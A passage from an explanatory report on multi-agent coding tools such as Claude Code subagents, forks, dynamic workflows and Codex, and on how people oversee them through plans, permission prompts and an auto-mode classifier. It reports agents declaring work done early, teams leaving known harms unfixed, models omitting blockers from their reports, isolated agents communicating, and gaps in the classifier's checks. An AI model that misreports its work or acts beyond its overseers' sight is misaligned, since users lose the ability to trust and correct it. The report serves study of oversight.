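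The default depth was still three layers in November 2026, and nothing limited the total number of subagents in a session. If every agent started five others, the third layer alone would have 125, so the limit of 20 running at once would take effect well before the tree was full. Users can also set a spending cap. According to Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026), Claude cannot start more subagents once a session reaches the cap, and those running in the background stop. The cap resembles Ought's budget of calls, but Ought's workers divide their budget among sub-questions in advance. Here the whole tree shares one budget, so a wasteful branch can use up money that other branches need.

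A new subagent normally starts with:

- a prompt that defines its role
- a message from its parent describing the task
- the user's standing instructions, from files named CLAUDE.md
- a snapshot of the state of the code repository
- any prewritten instructions that its definition lists
- the names of other agents it can message, if there are any.

A subagent does not receive the conversation so far or the files its parent has read. In the clinic website example, both subagents would have known the order of the dates if the user had written it in CLAUDE.md. If the user mentions a condition only in conversation, a subagent learns of it only if the parent passes it on.

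Two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, only search and read, and they skip the CLAUDE.md files to save time and money. Anthropic points out that most rules in those files need not reach the subagents, because the main agent still has the rules when it reads their results. This works for a rule about date formats but not for one about where to search, and Anthropic advises users to repeat any rule of the second kind when they ask for the search.

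A subagent returns only its final report to its parent. A subagent that has started others usually waits for their reports before writing its own, so a fact discovered in the third layer of subagents reaches the main agent only if three successive reports include it. If each report had a 90% chance of including it, the main agent would receive it 73% of the time. Wu and colleagues' book summaries lost details in the same way.

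Claude Code labels each returned report as the subagent's own words, without the user's authority, and flags some kinds of text that imitate instructions. These measures partly defend against the persuasive messages that Wentworth expected to spread up a large tree. They make it harder for a report to pass as an order from the user, but they do not check whether the report is true.

The main agent can also resume a finished subagent. Most subagents return an identifier when they finish, and a message sent to it restarts the subagent with its full history, including its earlier reasoning. The identifier works much like Ought's pointer to a consultant's state. Explore and Plan return no identifier, so the main agent cannot resume them.

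### Forks

A fork is a subagent that starts with its parent's instructions, tools, model and entire conversation. Its searches and other tool calls stay out of the parent's context, and only its result comes back. In August, Anthropic (2026) changed the default for interactive sessions so that Claude can start forks on its own initiative.

Forks satisfy Yan's first principle, that agents should share the full record of the work. Two forks building the clinic's website would both have a record of the order of the dates. They would still break Yan's second principle, because neither would have access to the choices the other was making at the same time.

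A fork inherits its parent's whole conversation, including any outdated conclusions, so it starts with little room in its context window if that conversation is already long. Anthropic recommends forks when a fresh subagent would need too much background, or when the user wants to try several approaches from the same point. Forks cost less than fresh subagents for tasks that need the same context, because a fork's first request can reuse the stored processing of the parent's conversation. A fork cannot start another fork.

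### Codex and OpenAI's multi-agent interface

OpenAI took a more cautious approach in its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, in June 2026 Codex started subagents only when the user asked for them, and by default those subagents could not start others.

Users could raise the limit, but OpenAI advised against it unless they needed recursion. A broad instruction to delegate can apply again at every layer, which makes the run slower, more expensive and harder to predict.

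OpenAI also offers a multi-agent interface to developers who build their own applications. In November 2026 it was in beta and had no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of subagents. By default, three subagents can be active at once across the whole tree. They all use the same model and the same tools, and OpenAI's automatic instructions tell each agent that the others are "equally intelligent and capable". The agents coordinate through six actions:

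| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Spawn | Creates a subagent and gives it a first task |
| Send a message | Leaves a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn |
| Follow up | Gives an existing subagent more work |
| Wait | Pauses until an update arrives |
| Interrupt | Stops an agent's current turn but keeps its context |
| List | Shows the tree, each agent's status and its latest task |

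When an agent spawns another, it can also choose how much of its own conversation to pass on, so the new agent can be anything from a nearly blank subagent to something like a fork.

Direct messages between subagents could prevent one of the failures in the clinic example. The subagent that finds that the old system rejects Sunday appointments could report this to the subagent building the form without going through the orchestrator, but it would first have to identify that the form depends on this fact. Messages help less with the date order, because neither subagent recognises that it has made a choice that affects the other.

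OpenAI encrypts the messages between agents, so a developer's program can record which agent wrote to which, but not what they wrote. This prevents the inspection that factored cognition was meant to make possible. Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a file, by default for 30 days.

In a related OpenAI product for running agents, subagents have separate contexts but share one set of files. OpenAI advises developers to keep short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent, and warns that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes.

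### Dynamic workflows

In late May 2026, Anthropic released dynamic workflows, which use a program to coordinate subagents. Claude writes a JavaScript script, and Claude Code runs it in the background. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* contrasts this with ordinary delegation, in which an orchestrator decides what to do after each result, and every result takes up space in its context window. In a workflow, the script contains the plan, including its loops and branches, and stores the results in variables, so only the final answer enters Claude's context.

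The script below extends an example from Anthropic's documentation. It looks for parts of a website's code that don't check whether a visitor has logged in, then has a second subagent check each finding. The listing omits the header and the definitions of the three answer formats.

```javascript
const found = await agent(
  'List every .ts file under src/routes/.', { schema: FILES })

const audits = await pipeline(found.files, file =>
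  agent(`List any handlers in ${file} with no login check.`,
    { schema: FINDINGS }))

const findings = audits.filter(Boolean).flatMap(a => a.findings)

const verdicts = await pipeline(findings, f =>
  agent(`Read ${f.file} and try to refute this: ${f.claim}`,
    { schema: VERDICT }))

return {
  confirmed: findings.filter((f, i) => verdicts[i] && !verdicts[i].refuted),
  unverified: findings.filter((f, i) => !verdicts[i]),
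  notAudited: found.files.filter((f, i) => !audits[i]),
}
```

Each `agent` call starts one subagent, and `pipeline` starts one for every item in a list. The `schema` makes a subagent return its answer in a fixed format that the script can use. The script works as follows:

1. One subagent lists the files, because the script itself cannot read the disk.
2. A separate subagent audits each file.
3. Ordinary code joins their findings into one list.
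4. A new subagent tries to refute each finding.
5. The script returns the findings that survived, those that nobody managed to check, and the files that nobody managed to audit.

Suppose there are 40 files and one audit fails. The other 39 audits produce 12 findings. The checkers confirm seven, refute four and fail to check one. The run uses 1 + 40 + 12 = 53 subagents. Claude receives the seven confirmed findings, the unverified finding and the name of the file to audit again, but none of the 40 audit conversations.

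The last two lists matter because a failed call returns an empty value. Anthropic's shorter example removes these values, so a file whose audit failed would be missing from the results without notice. Claude Code's built-in web research workflow instead reports a claim as unverified if the checkers could not examine it.

The second round of subagents, which checks the auditors' findings, removes false alarms but cannot find problems the auditors missed. If the auditors find 90% of the real problems and the checkers wrongly reject 5% of those, the final list contains 85.5% of the real problems. The checkers may also make the same mistakes as the auditors, since both run on the same model by default.

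A workflow can repeat work as well as divide it. For example, it can search for unreliable tests until two rounds in a row find nothing new, a stopping rule that BabyAGI lacked. It can also run a tournament in which subagents compare candidates two at a time and the script records the winners. By default, up to 16 subagents can run at once, and up to 1,000 over a whole run.

If a run stops partway, Claude Code can reuse saved results. It goes through the subagents in the order they started, then reruns the first one that failed and all later ones. If a script started A, B, C and D and only B failed, a relaunch would repeat C and D even if they didn't depend on B. Asthana and colleagues' design, which checked each step before going on, avoided such repetition.

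Workflows are much like recursive language models, but the root of a recursive language model keeps writing code as results come in, whereas Claude writes the whole workflow before it runs. The script can react to results in ways Claude anticipated, but if the task turns out to need a different split, Claude has to write a new version. A workflow's subagents are also full agents with tools, as in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*.

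### Three reasons for using a script

In Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria, who work on Claude Code, describe three problems that get worse the longer Claude works on a complex task in one context window.

The first, "agentic laziness", is stopping early and declaring the job done. Their example is a security review in which Claude deals with 35 of 50 items. A loop in a script does not stop at item 35, but it can only go through the list it receives, and in the audit above a subagent produces that list. If the subagent lists only 35 of the 50 files, the script will audit those 35 and report no failures.

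The second problem is that Claude tends to prefer its own results when judging them. A workflow can give the judging to a subagent that did not produce the work. Cognition's code reviewer worked best without the coding agent's context, which supports this approach. But the judge is usually a copy of the same model, so a new context does not remove a preference learned in training.

The third is a gradual drift away from the original goal, especially after compaction. It has the best independent support of the three, since Salle and colleagues also found that summaries lose rules. A script does not change during the run, so the hundredth subagent gets the same instructions as the first. The risk is instead that Claude leaves a rule out of the instructions when it writes the script, in which case the rule may be missing from every call.

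Shihipar and Bidasaria do not measure how much workflows reduce these problems. They warn that workflows can use far more tokens and that most ordinary coding tasks do not need five reviewers. A fair test would compare a workflow with a single agent given the same number of tokens.

### The Bun migration

Anthropic's main example of a large workflow is the conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used workflows to produce about 750,000 lines of Rust in 11 days, from first commit to merge, and that the new version passed 99.8% of the existing tests. This section relies only on Anthropic's account, and Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025.

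The work went through four stages:

1. One workflow worked out the lifetimes of the data in the Zig code. In Rust, a lifetime states how long a reference to a piece of data stays valid.
2. A second workflow wrote a Rust version of each Zig file that was meant to behave identically. Hundreds of subagents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file.
3. A loop built the program, ran the tests and fixed what failed.
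4. After the merge, an overnight workflow looked for unnecessary copying of data and proposed each improvement separately for final review.

Yan advised against this kind of parallel writing, but part of his objection no longer applied because the first stage settled many assumptions about the data before any subagent wrote the files.

The task was also unusually easy to divide and check. The old program was already split into files, each file precisely described its replacement, and a large set of tests existed before the work began. A new program whose design is undecided has none of these advantages. The case shows that a workflow can carry out a well-specified task on a very large scale, but it does not show that Claude can find a good split when the material is not already divided, which was Wentworth's concern.

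Anthropic does not report what the project cost or how many hours Sumner spent on it, and it does not compare the method with any other. The Rust version was not yet in production when Anthropic published the account.

### Matching the designs to HCH

None of these tools copies either version of HCH exactly.

| Design | Closest match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Explore subagents | Weak HCH | They can search the project's files |
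| Claude Code's other new subagents | Strong HCH | The tree has three layers by default |
| Forks | Neither | A copy starts with its parent's memory |
| Codex, with one layer | One round of amplification | A model takes the place of the human |
| OpenAI's multi-agent interface | Strong HCH | A parent can also pass on its own history |
| Dynamic workflows | Neither | A program decides what to do with the answers |

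Explore subagents come closest to workers in weak HCH because they start without seeing the conversation, answer once and change no files. Other subagents in Claude Code can edit files that later agents read, and some can exchange messages, as in strong HCH. The files are less orderly than the shared memory Zhu described, since most of them are part of the work itself rather than notes for other agents.

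A fork is a more complete copy than HCH allows, because it starts with its parent's entire conversation. The parent doesn't have to write a good question, but the fork lacks the fresh start that lets each worker in HCH concentrate on a small piece of the problem.

By default, Codex's agent tree is one layer deep, which matches a single round of Amplify(X). Codex has no distillation between tasks to give the effect of a deeper tree, so the depth increases only if the user changes the setting.

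In a dynamic workflow, Claude uses its judgment mainly when it writes the script. This resembles Ought's suggestion that one worker choose an approach and another carry it out, except that a program does most of the second worker's job. Unlike Hugh, a script can send an unplanned question only by passing the answers to another subagent and acting on the reply. Workflows also do not repeat further down the tree, because Claude Code does not let ordinary subagents start them.

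## Where people check the work of an agent tree

In HCH, a person reads every question and writes every answer. An agent tree usually has only one person, at the root. AutoGPT's user could approve every command because AutoGPT ran them one at a time. When dozens of subagents work at once, the person at the root has to choose what to look at. That person can approve a plan before the work starts, approve individual actions, answer questions, interrupt the work and review the result.

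### What reaches the person at the root

In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude explores the project and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit any files until the user approves it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and let Claude proceed, approve it but check each edit, or tell Claude what to change. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. Before a dynamic workflow runs, a similar prompt lets the user see the planned phases and open the script. Some settings skip this prompt, and it never appears when another program starts Claude Code.

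A plan describes how the main agent expects the work to go. A subagent two layers down may split its part in a way that isn't in the plan, so a person can control that work only while it is running.

In Manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's permission for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. When a subagent needs permission, the request appears in the main session with the subagent's name. If the user refuses, that one action is blocked and the subagent continues. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, it applies to the whole session, including the main agent.

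Codex had a similar arrangement in June 2026. Any agent could send a request for approval, and the user could open that agent's conversation before deciding. According to OpenAI, if an automated job had nobody to ask, the action failed and the error went back to the parent agent. The parent then had to find another way or report the failure.

Subagents in Claude Code cannot ask the user questions, because Anthropic withholds the tool for this even if a subagent's definition lists it. In the clinic example, a subagent that is unsure whether the day or the month comes first in a date has to guess or mention the problem in its report. If it mentions the problem, the main agent can ask the user and resume the subagent with the answer. In HCH, an unclear question goes back to the person who wrote it.

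A parent agent can correct a subagent partway through its task, but it cannot approve the subagent's pending requests or change its permissions. Anthropic lets only the user and the permission system do either. This rule stops agents from authorising each other, but it also prevents a parent from approving even a trivial request. In HCH the parent is a person, who could decide on such requests directly.

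The user can also open a running subagent's transcript, send it a message or stop it. If the user stops a subagent, Claude cannot restart it with a message until the user has resumed it. For workflows, Anthropic provides a view of each subagent's prompt, recent actions and result. The user can therefore inspect almost any part of the tree, but has to know which part to check.

### One approval or a thousand

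Suppose a workflow starts 100 subagents and each takes ten actions that need permission. A user who approves the plan and then every action has to give

1 + 100 × 10 = 1,001 approvals.

Approving 1,000 actions at ten seconds each takes a user about 2 hours and 47 minutes. A user who approves only the plan, and leaves the actions to an automatic check or to rules written in advance, gives one approval.

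That one approval covers 1,000 actions the user has not seen. Some of them depend on files that no agent has read yet, so even a user who reads the whole script cannot know exactly what the subagents will do. As a compromise, the user can write rules in advance to approve kinds of action instead of single ones. Anthropic recommends this for long workflows, so that they don't keep stopping for permission.

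### How people use their powers

People tend to stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

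Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise Claude but wait until something goes wrong to intervene. They may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

In a wider sample, from developers who build their own applications on Claude, people supervised harder work less. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

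People may approve an agent's actions without much checking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most commands are harmless and a plan contains more to disagree with, so this difference does not prove that users are careless with the prompts.

Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

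| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. Requiring both to agree would have raised this only to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse as they answered more prompts, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the run with 1,001 approvals, nearly all the prompts come after the fiftieth. If ten dangerous commands were spread evenly through that run, a user who performed like the testers would catch fewer than one on average, and auto mode would catch about nine.

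The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also does not report how often auto mode would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, which can stop useful work. The result is still strong evidence against relying on a person to approve a long series of commands.

Data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

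Many people had stopped checking commands before auto mode became the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Without an automatic check, these users' commands would often have run unchecked.

### A model that approves for the person

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives "approval fatigue" as the reason for building it: people who see too many prompts stop paying attention to them. The reviewing model, called the classifier, checks a subagent at three points:

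1. Before the subagent starts, the classifier reads its task and can block it.
2. While the subagent works, the classifier applies the same rules to its actions as to its parent's.
3. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did and can add a warning to its report.

These checks apply throughout the tree, which is too much for one person to keep up with. But the classifier checks for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the project, and does not assess the quality of the work. Ordinary edits to project files skip it. In the clinic example, auto mode would allow both edits that mixed up the dates.

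The classifier would be more useful for the user's other condition, that the agent must not change the patient records. Anthropic has it treat such a condition as a reason to block actions that would violate it, and by default it also blocks changes to the structure of a live database. A rule in the settings file survives compaction, but the classifier rereads the user's conditions from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove one, as it did for the agents in Salle and colleagues' tests.

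The classifier does not receive the results of the agents' actions, such as the contents of a web page. This keeps hostile text on the page from influencing the classifier directly. In a workflow, the classifier also does not treat the instructions in Claude's script as a request from the user, so Claude cannot authorise a risky action by writing it into the script.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an automated run with nobody to ask, Claude continues without the blocked action. The person at the root may then receive a result that is incomplete because of the block, and won't know about it unless the agents mention it.

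The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave auto mode's classifier more information about the project it was protecting, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to be hard to catch, so these rates don't measure how often the classifier misses dangerous actions in ordinary use.

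With auto mode, people do more of their work at the end. By default, it stops Claude from merging a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) until a human has approved it. On Team and Enterprise plans, people who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, which gives their colleagues more to review. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

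### Asking the person for help

A permission prompt asks only whether an agent may do something it has already chosen to do. A question can give the agent information it lacks. In its February study, Anthropic sorted the reasons why Claude stopped and why people interrupted it. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share (%) | Why people interrupted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35 | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32 |
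| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
| To clarify a vague request | 13 | They had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12 | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7 |
| To get approval | 11 | To change what they wanted | 5 |

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This does not show that it asked at the right moments. People most often interrupted because Claude lacked context or had made a mistake, and a subagent normally has even less context.

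In Magentic-UI, a research prototype Microsoft released in 2025, the user and an orchestrator edit the plan together before other agents carry it out. The user can take over partway through, and the system asks for approval before risky actions. Microsoft tested it on questions from GAIA, with a language model playing the user. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% when the simulated user had extra information about them. It asked for help in only 10% of the tasks.

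Occasional help can therefore make a large difference when the helper knows something the agents do not. But a simulated user always answers promptly and reads the question carefully, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a busy person would help.

*Human Tool* (February 2026) describes a related arrangement in which the agent calls a person for help on its own initiative. As in HCH, whoever is working on the problem decides what to ask, but in HCH that is a person, who asks a machine.

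Questions also interrupt the user, and companies have tried to reduce these interruptions. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking for clarification unless the user's instructions call for it. In Codex, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes a reasonable assumption where it can, but waits on decisions with serious consequences. To do this, an agent has to recognise that a decision is serious, and neither subagent did so with the clinic's date order.

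### Do problems found low in the tree reach the root?

A person who reviews only the final result depends on the agents to find problems and fix or report them. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether teams of agents do this as well as a single agent. They used five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to a preview of Mythos. In each team, a manager divided a programming task into eight parts, and eight coders did one part each. All nine agents ran on the same model and shared the same files, but the coders could not message each other.

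In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had records of 400 patients, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

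No program could do both. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The budget covers treatment for at most 14 patients, so staying within it means missing at least half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which mattered more. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their standard and measured how far the teams fell short of it on safety.

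The other programming task was to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which half were misinformation. The goals were again incompatible, because the most popular articles were mostly false.

| Model | Change in sepsis cases caught, team against single agent (points) | Change in share of recommended articles that were not misinformation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
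| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | About −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. People therefore learn little about how a team will behave on a task by testing a model alone or by testing a team on a different task.

A problem can reach the root only if some agent notices it and then acts. Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, seen that it was harmful and tried to fix it. The model had to support every "yes" with a quotation from the transcript.

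On average, an agent noticed the harm in about 27% of team runs on the sepsis task and 7% on the news task. In most runs, no agent could have told the manager about the problem because none had seen it. The coders shared the files and could have run the whole program, but they tended to stay within their own parts.

When agents did notice harm, they were less likely to fix it in a team than alone. Some said another agent should deal with it, and others argued that it was acceptable. In some cases an agent saw the harm but didn't fix it, defer to another agent, or defend it, which the researchers call "silent passthrough".

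Srinivasan and colleagues describe this as diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's average lead over the teams on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. Even the sepsis figure doesn't prove that these differences caused the lead, because the researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them at random.

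The researchers then tried several changes to the teams. The table gives the average gain over an unchanged team across the five models.

| Change | Sepsis (points) | News (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| A document on the safety of the whole system, written by the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole system | +26.4 | +1.5 |
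| Both the document and the responsible coder | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| A single agent in place of the team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

(The gains from the group chat on the sepsis task and from the responsible coder on the news task are small enough, given how much the results varied, to be chance.)

The responsible coder, which the researchers call a safety lead, could change any file, no matter who wrote it. Combining this role with the document worked most reliably and also helped in the worst runs. The group chat had inconsistent results. With it, Mythos Preview gained 54 points on the sepsis task, while Opus 4.6 lost three.

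Having agents review each other's parts did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Requiring coders to report any safety concern to the manager did not reliably help either. One likely reason is that a coder who never runs the whole program has no concern to report. Requiring agents to report problems up the tree therefore does little unless some agent is also assigned to look for them.

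The teams included no people, so the study does not test how well a human user would catch these problems. Its scores also do not show whether any agent explained that the goals were incompatible, which the person at the root would most need to know. That person could still do part of the safety lead's job by running the finished program on real data, which takes much less time than reading nine transcripts.

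Putting a person at every node would not necessarily solve the problem, since diffusion of responsibility affects people too. In HCH, workers who see only a small piece of the task could not run the whole program, so the root would have to ask someone to test it.

A single agent can also leave problems out of the report on its own work. In November 2026, OpenAI found that in two of its tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. In a tree, a parent that receives such a report may build on unfinished work, and a user who reads the parent's report will then have no reason to check the work further down the tree.

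Checking each agent separately can also miss what the agents do together. In August 2026, METR found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other.
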